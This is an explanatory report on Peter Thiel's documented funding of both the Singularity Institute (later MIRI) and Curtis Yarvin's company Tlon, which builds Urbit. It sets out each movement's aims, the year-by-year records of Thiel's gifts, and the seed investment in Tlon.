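# Technology investors who funded both the Singularity Institute and neoreactionary ventures

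## The two movements and what counts as funding both

Peter Thiel is an American technology investor who co-founded PayPal and bought an early stake in Facebook. He was one of the first large donors to the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 to work on superhuman artificial intelligence. Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that Thiel co-founded in 2005, later invested in the software company Tlon. The programmer Curtis Yarvin co-founded Tlon. Since 2007 he had been blogging under the pen name Mencius Moldbug, and his posts began neoreaction, an anti-democratic school of thought.

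Murdoch (2018) paired the two payments in *Silicon Valley's Dark Enlightenment?*, an article for HOPE not hate, a British group that campaigns against the far right. Whether the pairing is meaningful depends first on each recipient's purpose and the kind of money it received.

### The Singularity Institute

The Singularity is a predicted point at which machines smarter than humans make technological change too fast to foresee. A Singularitarian expects it and works to bring it about safely. Mark Plus coined the word "Singularitarian" but did little with it. Yudkowsky asked him for ownership of it when he decided to start a movement, and later said, in a remark quoted on the Alignment Forum, "I define the term to involve activism." *Singularitarianism*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays, connects this early sense with the movement around the institute.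 It notes that others, including Ray Kurzweil, have used the word without implying Yudkowsky's principles.

At first Yudkowsky wanted the Singularity soon. In *The Plan to Singularity*, most of which he wrote before the institute existed, he set a target date of 2010 and thought 2005 would be better. He expected AI to be easier to develop than enhanced human intelligence. Even then the aim was protective, since he described the Singularitarians' goal as the existence of at least one greater-than-human mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) pictured the last years before the Singularity as "a madhouse", with an AI on every personal computer and programmers openly discussing how to set it off.

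The institute first set out to speed up the development of AI, and its first backers were Brian and Sabine Atkins. Yudkowsky then came to worry that a machine much smarter than people could be a danger to them. By 2005, when the institute moved to Silicon Valley, its staff were working on how to identify and manage that danger. They still hoped for a superhuman machine, but a "friendly" one, designed to be safe from the outset and to stay safe as it changed.

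The institute sold its name and its conference, the Singularity Summit, in December 2012, and a month later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In January 2024 MIRI announced that it had shifted its priorities to policy and public communication, and it called for an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Donations in 2006 funded work toward a safe superhuman AI, but donations today largely fund a campaign to stop people from building one.

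### Neoreaction

Yarvin opened his blog, Unqualified Reservations, in 2007 with "A formalist manifesto", in which he said he had decided "to build a new ideology". Smith and Burrows (2021), in *Software, Sovereignty and the Post-Neoliberal Politics of Exit*, regard the blog as neoreaction's founding text. In 2012 the British philosopher Nick Land reworked its ideas in a long essay, *The Dark Enlightenment*, which gave the movement its other name. Land's summary was useful to the movement because Yarvin wrote at enormous length. Murdoch quotes Michael Anissimov, an early neoreactionary, admitting in 2013 that very few of Yarvin's fans had read anywhere near all of his writing.

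*Against political freedom* (2007), a post on Unqualified Reservations, already contains the core doctrine, which starts from the claim that democracy has failed. Yarvin put liberal democracy in the same family as fascism and communism, in answer to the usual objection that it defeated both and that they were worse. He argued that all three grew out of the democratic movement of the nineteenth century, and that each claims to speak for the People and works hard to manage public opinion. He defined a political party as a group that exists to seize power. In his account, a party that wins complete control can divert the state's revenue to its supporters, and its leaders hold their places by violence because there is no accepted rule for choosing them. He called totalitarianism democracy "in its full-blown, most malignant form". He thought states with two or more parties do better only because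 no party can openly pocket the revenue, so the parties often settle for professional management.

Yarvin's history is weak on an important point, the origins of the First World War. He found it hard to imagine the war in a world where the Hohenzollerns, Habsburgs and Romanovs still ruled, but all three dynasties were on their thrones in 1914, and their governments were among those that started it. He would presumably say that these were no longer proper monarchies, since he thought Prussia had already sunk into "quasi-democratic nationalist militarism". That would make his claim very hard to test, because anything bad a monarchy does could be blamed on democracy.

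The second claim is that the replacement should be neocameralism, a system Yarvin named after the administrative philosophy of Frederick the Great's Prussia. He defined a state as "a business which owns a country". Investors hold shares in the state, and each share carries one vote and a fraction of the profit. The shareholders elect a board, which hires and fires the managers. Residents are customers and have no vote.

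The share price is supposed to protect residents. In Yarvin's example, the state is funded by a property tax. Every owner declares a price for each property, pays tax on that price, and has to sell to anyone who offers it. Owners who declare too much overpay the tax, and those who declare too little lose the property to a buyer. If a contract fixes the tax rate, the state can raise its income only by raising the value of its land, so it has a reason to avoid making the country a worse place to live. It keeps its promises because breaking its own laws would frighten people off and lower its share price. Residents would have wide personal freedom, including freedom of speech, but no political freedom, "because there is no politics". The economics site Econlib reproduces a passage in which Yarvin names Singapore, Dubai and Hong Kong as places that treat their customers well, though he says none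 comes near the ideal.

An ordinary company obeys its shareholders because courts and police can enforce their rights. A sovereign company has no such authority above it, so its chief executive could keep the army and ignore the board. Yarvin's remedy was to put cryptographic locks on all government weapons, down to small arms, so that disloyal units could not fire them. Scott Alexander, a blogger from the rationalist community (the readers and writers who gathered around Yudkowsky's essays and LessWrong), discusses the scheme in Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out* and treats it as speculative fiction that is clever in places.

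Competition was a further safeguard. In *Patchwork*, Yarvin (2008) proposed breaking up existing countries into tens or hundreds of thousands of small sovereign corporations. Residents who disliked one could move to another. He wrote that the design "is all 'exit,' no 'voice'", using a distinction from the economist Albert Hirschman. Voice means trying to change an institution from within, by voting or complaining, and exit means leaving it, for instance for a new city or a platform at sea. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Ever Happened To Neoreaction?*, Alexander complains that Yarvin never explained what would happen if the rulers of these little states were evil.

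Yarvin's third claim, which explains why so few people agree with the other two, is that universities and the press form an informal ruling church, which he called the Cathedral. *Neoreactionarism When Gramsci met Ayn Rand* (2022), a contributor's post on the left-leaning community site Daily Kos, quotes his short definition, "journalism plus academia", and his comparison of the Cathedral to the Church in medieval society. Smith and Burrows use the word more broadly to include the civil service as well. On this theory, nobody has to run the Cathedral, because its members share a creed of equality and democracy and teach it to everyone else.

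In *The Darkness Before the Right*, published in The Awl, Park MacDougald writes that all neoreactionaries reject democracy, egalitarianism and the belief in steady historical progress, and that even those who are not white supremacists tend to believe in inherited differences, a view that "bleeds easily into outright racism". Yarvin has argued that white people have higher inherited IQs than black people. One of his admirers, who edits the online archive of his Moldbug blog, *Unqualified Reservations*, instead describes neoreaction as a search for "secure, responsible, and effective government" and warns readers not to take everything in the blog literally.

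All this describes Yarvin's doctrine from roughly 2007 to 2013, before Tlon took its first outside money, and not his later politics. Alexander argues that the early Moldbug feared an elected strongman more than almost anything, because such a ruler would answer to no board and owe his position to a crowd, and that Yarvin dropped this fear once Donald Trump had a real chance of taking power.

The two movements' writings hardly overlap. Yudkowsky and his colleagues asked what happens when a machine becomes smarter than its makers, and how to design one so that people survive it. Yarvin asked who should rule a country. People can want a state with shareholders without having a view about AI, and a theory of machine intelligence doesn't settle whether residents should vote. Some people read both sets of writing. Murdoch notes that Yarvin took part in rationalist discussions before he had his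 own blog, and compiles what LessWrong readers said about their politics in the forum's surveys. In 2012, 30 of 1,195 respondents called themselves reactionary; in 2016, 28 of 3,060 (less than 1%) called themselves neoreactionary. In the 2016 survey, 112 people thought the site was too tolerant of neoreaction, four times as many as called themselves neoreactionary.

### Gifts, shares and campaign money

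A charitable gift gives the donor no ownership or financial return, though an American donor usually gets a tax deduction. The charity's annual tax return, Form 990, is public and shows its income, spending and officers' pay, but the public copy normally omits donors' names. A gift from personal funds can therefore stay hidden unless the charity or the donor discloses it. Gifts through a private foundation are much easier to trace because the foundation must list the recipient and amount of each grant in its own return.

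People buy equity in a company in the hope of profit, which is enough to explain an investment whether the investor admires the founder's opinions, dislikes them or never asked about them. Private companies do not have to publish the names of their shareholders. Many file a short notice with the Securities and Exchange Commission when they raise money, but the notice gives the amount and generally not the investors, so outsiders depend on funding announcements, the holdings that venture firms list on their websites, and the press.

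A venture firm's partners decide where to invest, but much of the money comes from pension funds, universities and wealthy families. Saying that Founders Fund invested in Tlon is therefore different from saying that Thiel paid Yarvin. Thiel co-founded the firm and had his own money in it, but other people's money went into Tlon too, and the investment alone doesn't show which partner wanted it.

A campaign contribution improves the preferred candidate's chance of winning and sometimes gets the donor a hearing afterwards, but it brings no shares or tax deduction. Of the three kinds of funding, it leaves the best record. Federal campaigns and super PACs (political committees that may accept unlimited sums) must report the name and employer of every donor who gives more than $200, along with the date and amount. The record is incomplete because political nonprofits can often spend on elections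 without publicly naming their donors.

Writers on this subject often blur these forms of funding. Murdoch calls Thiel's money for the Seasteading Institute, which promotes self-governing settlements at sea, an "investment", and Smith and Burrows call the institute a start-up. It is a nonprofit, in which nobody can own shares, so Thiel's money was a gift. Smith and Burrows are more careful about Yarvin, whose company they describe as "indirectly funded by Thiel".

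### The test for a common patron

A common patron is a person who put documented money into both neoreaction and an early organization concerned with AI risk, such as the Singularity Institute. Neoreaction has never had a central organization to fund, so some of the payments cited as support for it are much stronger evidence than others.

Money for a neoreactionary's own business, such as Tlon, is the strongest evidence of funding neoreaction, because it pays his salary and builds what he wants built, whatever the investor's motive. Money for a project that neoreactionaries admire but do not run is weaker evidence. Some of them see seasteading as a way out of democratic states, as Murdoch reports, but the project has had other supporters in Silicon Valley. Patri Friedman, who founded the Seasteading Institute, was himself interested in neoreaction but wanted to change it. In a 2014 Facebook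 post, he welcomed the fact that Yarvin had inspired a whole school, and hoped to create "a more politically correct dark enlightenment" with anti-racism and anti-sexism added. Money for a politician who cites neoreactionary writers is the weakest evidence. JD Vance, now the US vice president, has named Yarvin as an influence, but a Senate candidate takes many positions, and a donor may care about any of them. Only money for a neoreactionary's own business is enough to make an investor a patron of both movements, though the other two kinds can add to the case.

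"Documented" means supported by a public filing, a statement by the payer or the recipient, or reporting that gives a basis for the claim. Friendship does not count as funding. Yarvin spent election night in 2016 as Thiel's guest and came away believing that Thiel was "fully enlightened", but this is evidence of their acquaintance, not of funding. A payment to another right-wing or libertarian cause counts only if a neoreactionary runs it.

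Michael Anissimov is a harder case because he worked for the institute from 2004 until 2013 and went on to write for the neoreactionary movement. Murdoch lists him among Thiel's links to the movement. Donors to the institute helped pay Anissimov's wages, but for work on AI. If that counted as funding neoreaction, every donor to the institute in those years would be a patron of the movement, including people who had never heard of it. Thiel meets the test without Anissimov because of Tlon, although the Tlon money came through a fund.

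## Peter Thiel's gifts to the Singularity Institute

Brian and Sabine Atkins funded the Singularity Institute in its first years, when it had very little money. A 2004 drive raised $35,000 in three months, according to *Singularity Institute* (2011), a blog's copy of the Wikipedia article on the organization. After the institute moved from Atlanta to Silicon Valley in early 2005, Thiel, who then ran the hedge fund Clarium Capital, became an adviser and later one of its main donors.

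Much of the detail about the next few years comes from *SIAI* (2011), a LessWrong reader's post examining the institute's tax returns. (SIAI stands for Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.) *SIAI* found that the institute relied heavily on a few large donors, not on small gifts from enthusiasts as the writer had expected. Unusually, the institute's 2009 return included details of major gifts from several earlier years.

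### The gifts year by year

Thiel often gave through matching offers, in which a large donor promises to add a dollar for every dollar that other people give, up to a ceiling. This gives small donors a reason to give before the deadline, and the large donor pays the full sum only if enough of them do. The institute also needed small donors to keep its legal status as a public charity. An American charity usually has to get about a third of its support from the public to keep that status, and a large donor's gifts count toward that third only up to 2% of the charity's total support. A charity that depends too much on one rich person can therefore fall under the stricter rules for private foundations. The institute once warned its supporters that it was running short of public support by this measure, and that small gifts would allow it to accept more from its major backers.

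Thiel's first dated gift matched other donations to the Singularity Challenge, a drive the institute finished in February 2006. He matched up to $100,000, for a total of $200,000. The institute planned to spend the money on more full-time staff, another research fellow and a conference at Stanford. Since the drive ended so early in the year, Thiel may have made the offer in 2005, which would explain why his funding is sometimes said to start then. The donations fit 2006 better, since *SIAI* shows them starting to rise steadily that year. However, *SIAI* cites the institute, not a tax return, for Thiel's 2006 gift.

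The size of Thiel's 2007 gift is less clear. In May the institute announced a $400,000 matching challenge, and later accounts usually credit him with half of the match. The institute's announcement, quoted in Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* (2007), thanks its "matching fund donors" in the plural. But the same post, on a longevity blog, called the challenge "funded by Peter Thiel", and Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) described it as backed by him, so a reader of either could easily conclude that he gave the full $400,000.

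The tax return shows a still lower figure. The LessWrong writer took three large 2007 gifts from it: $125,000 from Thiel, $75,000 from Brian Cartmell and $123,000 from Robert F. Zahra Jr. The institute had counted both sides of the match in its $200,000 drive the year before. If it did the same in 2007, the matching donors had to give only $200,000, which is exactly the sum of Thiel's and Cartmell's gifts. This is a guess from the arithmetic, and Thiel could instead have pledged more and paid the rest in 2008. Still, $125,000 is the safest figure for 2007, because it is the only one based on a record of money received.

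By 2010 he was giving more. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed the institute's staff in early 2011 and published his notes (Karnofsky 2011). The staff told him that they had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel, and that they spent about $500,000 a year. Thiel's gift was enough to cover the salaries of all four full-time employees, which came to about $226,000 by the staff's rough figures: $80,000 for Yudkowsky, $60,000 for the president, Michael Vassar, $50,000 for the chief operating officer, Amy Willey, and $36,000 for the researcher Anna Salamon.

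In December 2010 Thiel held an event called Breakthrough Philanthropy, where he presented eight unusual nonprofits, including the Singularity Institute and the Seasteading Institute, to wealthy people from Silicon Valley. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes* reported that his foundation offered to match each guest's gifts made before New Year's Day, up to $1,000 per organization. Xconomy's reporter guessed that about 200 people attended, so the matching gifts to the Singularity Institute could have totaled at most about $200,000. The total was probably much lower, since few guests at such events give the maximum to every cause. The $250,000 that the staff mentioned to Karnofsky may already include this money.

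Other donors paid for some of the institute's donation matches. Discover's *Singularity Institute Research Challenge* names five sponsors of a $100,000 offer in early 2010: Edwin Evans, Rolf Nelson, Henrik Jonsson, Jason Joachim and Robert Lecnik. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) credits a $115,000 match to "several major donors" without naming them. Thiel may have been among them, but the newsletter doesn't show that he was.

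Thiel funded MIRI's match the following winter, giving a dollar for every dollar donated until January 15, 2014. MIRI announced that he would give three dollars for every dollar from new large donors, defined as people who had previously given less than $5,000 in total and now gave or pledged at least that much. A pledge of $834 a month for six months qualified. The staff warned that they might never be able to offer a three-to-one match again.

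His last gift that can be dated came a year later. MIRI's *2014 winter matching challenge* (2014) says that Thiel had pledged $150,000 unconditionally and another $100,000 if other donors matched it. Eighty-three people gave, and the full $100,000 was matched. MIRI's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) confirms that the match raised $200,000 in all, half of it from Thiel. *Timeline of AI safety*, a chronology of the field, says 2015 appears to be the last year he donated. The dates are compatible because the match stayed open until January 10, 2015, and some of the money could have arrived after the new year. Thiel has since said that he lost interest as the institute grew more pessimistic about AI.

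| Period | Form of the gift | Amount from Thiel |
|---|---|---|
| To February 2006 | Match in a $200,000 drive | $100,000 |
| 2007 | Gift in the year of the $400,000 challenge | $125,000 |
| Year before February 2011 | Gifts reported by the staff | $250,000 |
| Winter 2013–14 | Match, at three to one for new large donors | Depended on other donors |
| Winter 2014–15 | $150,000 outright and a $100,000 match | $250,000 |

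The four known amounts add up to $725,000. MIRI credits the Thiel Foundation with $1,627,000, so more than half of that came in other years or through matches of unknown size, such as the one in 2013.

### MIRI's donor list

The larger figure comes from *Top Contributors*, a public list of donors that MIRI last updated on April 30, 2026. The Thiel Foundation has the largest total among the past contributors. MIRI counts donors as recent if they gave at least $500 in the past five years, so the foundation has given MIRI less than $500, and probably nothing, since the spring of 2021.

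Several of the recent contributors have given much more than Thiel. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy has given $15.9 million; Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, $5.4 million; and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grantmaker, $3.4 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has given $1,631,447, which is within $4,447 of Thiel's total. Thiel's gifts make up 4.1% of the $39,845,920 listed for all recent and past contributors.

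The 4.1% figure is too high as a share of everything the organization has ever received, because the list covers only people who gave at least $5,000 and wished to be named. It omits Brian and Sabine Atkins, without whom the institute could hardly have started, and Zahra, whose 2007 gift was almost as large as Thiel's.

Some of the missing donors gave much more than that. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists everyone who has given at least $500,000, including three anonymous Ethereum investors. It places one of them, who gave in 2018 and 2021, above Open Philanthropy. The named donors are listed in order of how much they gave, so if the anonymous ones are too, this investor has given more than $15.9 million.

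Tax returns include anonymous donations, so they can be used to check Thiel's share of the institute's funding. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page in ProPublica's database of nonprofit filings, lists yearly contributions from 2010 to 2024 that total about $61.6 million. Even if Thiel gave his entire $1,627,000 in that period, it would be 2.6% of the total. His lifetime share must be lower, since a full count would add donations from before 2010 and after 2024.

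The list could also be wrong in smaller ways. For recent contributors, MIRI's totals include "matching funds leveraged", which seems to mean that MIRI added matching funds to the total of the donor whose gift triggered them. If so, the list could count a dollar that Thiel paid to match another donor's gift twice, once under each name. And since the entry is for the Thiel Foundation, it may leave out money that Thiel gave from his own account, perhaps including his early gifts. These problems probably have little effect on the result compared with the choice of years, which changes it a great deal.

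### His share in the years he gave

The institute's revenue from 2010 to 2014 was $6,345,428, according to ProPublica. Thiel gave at most $1,402,000 of that, or 22%, which is MIRI's total of $1,627,000 for his gifts minus the $225,000 he gave in 2006 and 2007. This assumes that the total includes those early gifts and that he gave nothing in 2008 and 2009. He gave at least $500,000, or 8%, in the two later dated gifts, but that figure is certainly too low because it leaves out the 2013 match. If he spread the undated money evenly over 2008, 2009, 2011, 2012 and 2013, his share was about 16%.

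Thiel's share of the funding is easier to work out for single years. By the staff's rough figures, he gave between 36% and 50% of the money raised in the year before February 2011. The staff probably underestimated the total, since Willey wrote to Karnofsky after the interview that receipts for 2009 alone had been $631,794 and that 2010 would be higher. The institute's return for 2010 lists $914,898 in revenue, including $756,002 in donations, so $250,000 is 27% of revenue and a third of donations. His 2014 pledge of the same amount equaled about a fifth of that year's donations.

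| Thiel's money | Measured against | Share |
|---|---|---|
| $1,627,000 | All named gifts on MIRI's list | 4.1% |
| $1,627,000 | All donations, 2010–2024 | At most 2.6% |
| $500,000 to $1,402,000 | All revenue, 2010–2014 | 8% to 22% |
| $250,000 | Revenue in 2010 | About 27% |
| $250,000 | Donations in 2014 | About 20% |

Thiel's share of MIRI's lifetime funding is so small because most of the money arrived after he had left. In 2021 alone, MIRI received $25.8 million in contributions, more than five times its donations for 2010 to 2014 combined. The lifetime share is the right measure of whether Thiel paid for MIRI as it is now, and he mostly didn't. But only the money the institute had while it was small is relevant to how far it depended on him then.

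The Singularity Institute had small reserves. In 2009 it reported a theft of $118,803, nearly as much as Thiel had given in 2007. At the end of 2010 its net assets were $439,831, less than half of what it spent the next year. Thiel was its most important donor around 2010, and losing his $250,000 a year would probably have meant cutting staff or programs. The institute might still have stayed open, because five other people had put up $100,000 to match donations that same year and Tallinn had begun to give.

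The sums were small for Thiel. ProPublica's *The Thiel Foundation* puts the foundation's charitable spending in 2014 at $11.2 million, so $250,000 was a little over 2% of it. Although the gift covered about a fifth of the institute's donations, its size alone is weak evidence of how strongly he felt about the cause.

### Advice, endorsement and the Singularity Summits

Thiel was an adviser to the institute, a much weaker position than director, because directors vote on the budget and choose the executives. Some other donors joined the board. A commenter on *SIAI* wrote in 2011 that the board consisted of Vassar, Yudkowsky and three major recent donors, but didn't name the three. Edwin Evans, one of the five sponsors of the early 2010 match, was chairman by 2014. That year's return doesn't list Thiel among the directors and officers, although he was still giving. Even without a vote, a donor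 of his size has influence because he can stop giving.

Thiel's name was also useful to the institute. When Karnofsky complained that few impressive people endorsed its mission, the staff answered that their two biggest supporters were probably Thiel and Tallinn. Karnofsky already knew about Thiel and was still unconvinced, but he thought a conversation with Tallinn might change his mind. Thiel's foundation in turn used the name of the institute, which then had four full-time employees. In a flyer for its new fellowship, which offered $100,000 each to twenty people under 20, the Thiel Foundation (2010) promised mentors who were veterans of "Facebook, Paypal, and the Singularity Institute".

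The most public part of the relationship was the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that the institute started with Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and writer who did most to popularize the Singularity. The first one took place at Stanford on May 13, 2006. The announcement, *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, listed speakers including Thiel, Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, the novelist Cory Doctorow and Sebastian Thrun, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory. Few of these people worked for the institute or shared all of its views. The conference let the institute's staff share a stage with much better-known people while its donors were in the room.

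In 2007 the Summit moved to San Francisco and grew to two days. Thiel was master of ceremonies and held a party at his house beforehand. The institute's director, Tyler Emerson, said in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* (2007), "Only a small group of scientists are aware of the central issues", and gave this as the reason for holding a conference. Tickets cost $50, so *SIAI* is wrong that the Summit was free until 2008. The event cost the institute $101,577, an amount equal to most of what Thiel gave in 2007, though no evidence links his gift to that expense.

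Later Summits took place in San Jose in 2008 and New York in 2009. By 2010 the conference was making a small profit. In 2011 the institute's program income, mostly from the Summit, reached $282,134, or 30% of its revenue, which made it somewhat less dependent on large donors. Thiel kept attending and spoke at the New York Summit in 2011. When the institute sold the conference at the end of 2012, it put most of the proceeds into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team".

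### The introduction to DeepMind

The best-documented result of Thiel's tie to the institute is his investment in DeepMind, a London company that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in 2010 to build general artificial intelligence. They had no product to sell, and most investors then thought the goal was decades away or impossible. Thiel was one of the few rich people known to take it seriously, and the founders could find him at the Singularity Summit.

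Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the 2010 Summit in San Francisco, and they met Thiel at a party at his house. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and knew that Thiel was a strong player. By his account, he talked to Thiel about chess instead of pitching DeepMind, and this got him a proper meeting. Thiel and Founders Fund became early investors. Tallinn, the institute's other prominent backer, also invested. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and it is now part of Google's main AI laboratory.

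This money was an equity investment, and none of it went to the institute. DeepMind might have found other backers, since its founders were unusually able and at least Tallinn was interested. But the founders met Thiel at an event the institute ran, and he then invested.

In early 2011, Karnofsky suggested that the institute's researchers publish or sell some of their technical work to prove their ability. The staff replied that spreading knowledge useful for building general AI could "work directly against our mission". Yet a few months earlier, the institute's own conference had helped a company that meant to build general AI find one of its first investors.

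## The investment in Curtis Yarvin's company

The main evidence that Thiel funded neoreaction is that his firm, Founders Fund, invested in Tlon, the San Francisco company that Yarvin co-founded in 2013 to build a computer network called Urbit. The investment helped pay for a neoreactionary's work, but it is harder to tell whether the firm was interested in the software or in Yarvin himself. The answer depends on what Urbit is, who decided to invest and how well Thiel knew Yarvin.

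### How Urbit works

Yarvin began work on Urbit in 2002, five years before he started his blog. He wanted everyone to have a personal server, an always-online program that holds its owner's messages, files and apps, instead of leaving these with companies such as Facebook and Google. The servers connect directly to one another. Yarvin rebuilt almost everything from scratch, including two programming languages and an operating system, which helps explain the slow progress. People mostly use Urbit for messages and group chats. The magazine The Point estimated in 2022 that it had a few thousand active users.

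Each server needs an address, which is also its owner's identity on the network, and the supply is fixed. A galaxy, the highest rank, has an address 8 binary digits long, so there are 2^8, or 256, galaxies. Stars have 16-digit addresses and planets have 32-digit ones. Subtracting the shorter addresses leaves 2^16 − 2^8 = 65,280 stars and 2^32 − 2^16 = 4,294,901,760 planets, or about one planet for every two people on Earth. Galaxies issue stars, and stars issue planets and serve them much as an internet provider would. An ordinary user needs only a planet. Besides its financial use, scarcity discourages spam, because spammers must pay for each identity and risk losing that money.

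Galaxy owners form a "Galactic Senate", which elects the board of the Urbit Foundation. According to Urbit's own history, this nonprofit split off from Tlon in 2021 and now leads work on the core software.

Tlon has made money by selling addresses and services. In June 2016 it sold blocks of addresses to early users for more than $200,000, and they sold out in about four hours, according to The Verge's *Alt-right darling Mencius Moldbug wanted to destroy democracy* (2017). Tlon later charged a monthly fee to run people's planets for them, and by 2024 it offered free hosting along with a messaging app. Its greatest asset was probably the addresses it kept. Compact's *The Rise and Fall of Urbit* (2025) cites a count by the technologist Francis Tseng, who found that in 2019 Tlon, its staff and the Foundation's staff owned 185 of the 256 galaxies and almost 38,000 stars. A share in Tlon was therefore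 partly a claim on addresses that would become valuable if enough people used Urbit.

### Yarvin's politics in the design

In a 2010 design sketch, Yarvin divided Urbit's users into lords, dukes and earls, a structure he called "digital feudalism". He gave himself the title of prince and wrote that the prince "has reserved 32 duchies for his exclusive personal benefit", as payment for eight years of unpaid work. In a passage of the sketch that The Verge also quotes, he justified the scheme in more liberal terms as "standard Lockean libertarian homesteading theory", meaning that whoever first works unclaimed land comes to own it.

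The names from astronomy later replaced the noble titles. In 2022 Josh Lehman, then the Foundation's executive director, denied that Urbit was digital feudalism. He also told Astra Magazine that the hardest part of his earlier job at Tlon had been distancing Urbit from Yarvin. Lehman had an obvious interest in saying so, but other people had been building the network for years by then.

Renaming the ranks did not change who held power. Only galaxy owners can vote, and those with more galaxies have more votes. Yarvin has called this arrangement a "transparent plutocracy". Planet owners cannot vote, but they can move to another star and take their data with them. This closely resembles the neocameral state, in which shareholders vote and residents' only recourse is to leave. Adina Glickstein, who wrote the Compact article after using Urbit for several years, concludes that the project's government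 grew directly out of Yarvin's monarchism.

The ranks are weaker evidence than they look. Ordinary internet addresses are also distributed from the top down, with a global body giving large blocks to regional registries, which pass smaller ones to internet providers. Votes in proportion to ownership are normal in companies. A star also has far less power over a planet than Yarvin's sovereign corporation would have over a resident. It has no police, and nobody can throw a user off the network, though a private group can expel one. Changing stars is also much easier than changing countries, which means leaving behind a home, job and relatives.

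In an email to The Verge, Yarvin described the United States as a dysfunctional republic and the internet as a cluster of corporate despotisms. He prescribed "efficient monarchism" for the first and "liberating republicanism" for the second. Galen Wolfe-Pauly, Tlon's chief executive, also complained that Facebook and Google were "giant monarchies". The word "republicanism" overstates how widely power is shared in Tlon's network, where 256 votes govern 4.3 billion addresses. But it fits how the software treats its users, who own their identities and can keep their own data.

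Distributed Web of Care, a project on the ethics of decentralized networks, asks instead what people might make possible by supporting Urbit. It points out that Thiel used earlier money and influence to build Palantir, whose software helps governments with surveillance and deportation. By this argument, a successful Urbit would be dangerous because it would make Yarvin rich and respected, even if its design were politically neutral.

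The design reflects some of Yarvin's politics, above all the preference for exit over voice, and so is evidence of what he wanted to build. But an investor could like the same features for ordinary business reasons, because scarce addresses can rise in price and a company that holds most of the votes keeps control of its product.

### The seed money and later funding

The usual figure for Tlon's seed round, its first outside investment, is $1.1 million from Founders Fund and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz together. It comes from *Live Work Work Work Die*, a 2018 book by the journalist Corey Pein. Wolfe-Pauly confirmed to The Verge that Founders Fund had invested but would not discuss figures, so how much each firm invested is unknown. Even if Founders Fund had put in the whole amount, it would be about two-thirds of the $1,627,000 that MIRI credits to the Thiel Foundation, and some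 of it would have come from people other than Thiel.

Many accounts name Peter Thiel as the investor and leave out his firm. The Bulwark's *Curtis Yarvin’s Cranky Yearnings* says Tlon started "with seed money from Peter Thiel", and The Point calls Urbit "backed by Peter Thiel and Andreessen Horowitz". The Information's *The Far-Right Guru Who Has Befriended Silicon Valley’s Extreme Factions* (2024) more precisely names the two firms as the investors. Naming Thiel has some basis because some of the firm's money is his own, but it implies a personal decision that nobody has documented.

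Urbit's later funding came largely from sales of addresses. The Foundation paid for its work by selling galaxies to venture investors, as Lehman explained in CoinDesk's *'Wartime CEO'* (2024). A galaxy's owner can resell it and gets a vote in the Senate, but does not get a share in Tlon. In early 2025 Andreessen Horowitz paid another $4 million for addresses, according to Lane Rettig's *Urbit Isn’t Alright* (2025). Rettig, a former Ethereum Foundation employee who owns some Urbit addresses, did not know the terms. Neither he nor CoinDesk names Founders Fund among the later buyers.

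| Payer | Recipient | Form | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiel's fellowship program, 2011 | John Burnham | Grant to a person | $100,000 |
| Founders Fund and Andreessen Horowitz | Tlon | Equity (seed round) | $1.1 million together |
| Early users, 2016 | Tlon | Purchase of addresses | More than $200,000 |
| Venture investors, after 2021 | Urbit Foundation | Purchase of galaxies | Unknown |
| Andreessen Horowitz, 2025 | Urbit | Purchase of addresses | $4 million |

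Astra Magazine reports that Thiel has also backed public events for Urbit. This could be his most direct support for the project, because sponsors usually get publicity rather than shares. But without an amount, or a record of whether he or one of his organizations paid, the report adds little to the evidence from the seed investment. Urbit's enthusiasts also had a motive to talk up the connection. One of them asked Astra's reporter whether she knew what had happened to the last magazine that crossed Thiel and Yarvin, presumably meaning Gawker, which went bankrupt after a lawsuit Thiel secretly financed.

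### The fellowship for John Burnham

John Burnham received $100,000 in 2011 as one of the first recipients of the Thiel Foundation's fellowship, before Tlon existed, and The Verge reported that he spent it on unrelated projects. Lists of Thiel's payments to Tlon often include this money alongside the seed money, but it was not a payment to the company. *Urbit Foundation*, a lesson from a computing course at the University of Illinois at Urbana–Champaign, names Burnham as a founder of Tlon with Yarvin and Wolfe-Pauly in 2013. By 2017 he no longer worked with the other two.

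The fellowship helps explain how Tlon might have reached Founders Fund. Thiel's foundation had picked Burnham two years earlier, and its fellows could meet people around Thiel much more easily than most first-time founders could. Burnham may have made the introduction, although no one involved has said so.

### When investors could have known who Yarvin was

If Founders Fund invested without knowing that Yarvin was Moldbug, the money could hardly have been meant to support his politics. Pein, who wrote several articles on the subject for the left-wing magazine The Baffler, described Moldbug as "comfortably anonymous" until TechCrunch revealed his name. TechCrunch's *Geeks for Monarchy*, published on November 22, 2013, identified him as Yarvin, an entrepreneur with a startup called Tlon. About six months later, Pein's *Mouthbreathing Machiavellis*, also in The Baffler, gave a longer account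 of Yarvin's life and his links with Thiel.

Yarvin had never hidden his identity very carefully, though. In 2010 he used the Moldbug blog to recommend a technical blog about Urbit by his "good friend, C. Guy Yarvin". The Seasteading Institute, which Thiel funded, put him on the program of its 2009 conference, though he did not speak. In 2012 he spoke in person as Moldbug at a California conference and proposed dismissing all government employees. People in Thiel's circle who read the blog could have known the author's name years before TechCrunch printed it.

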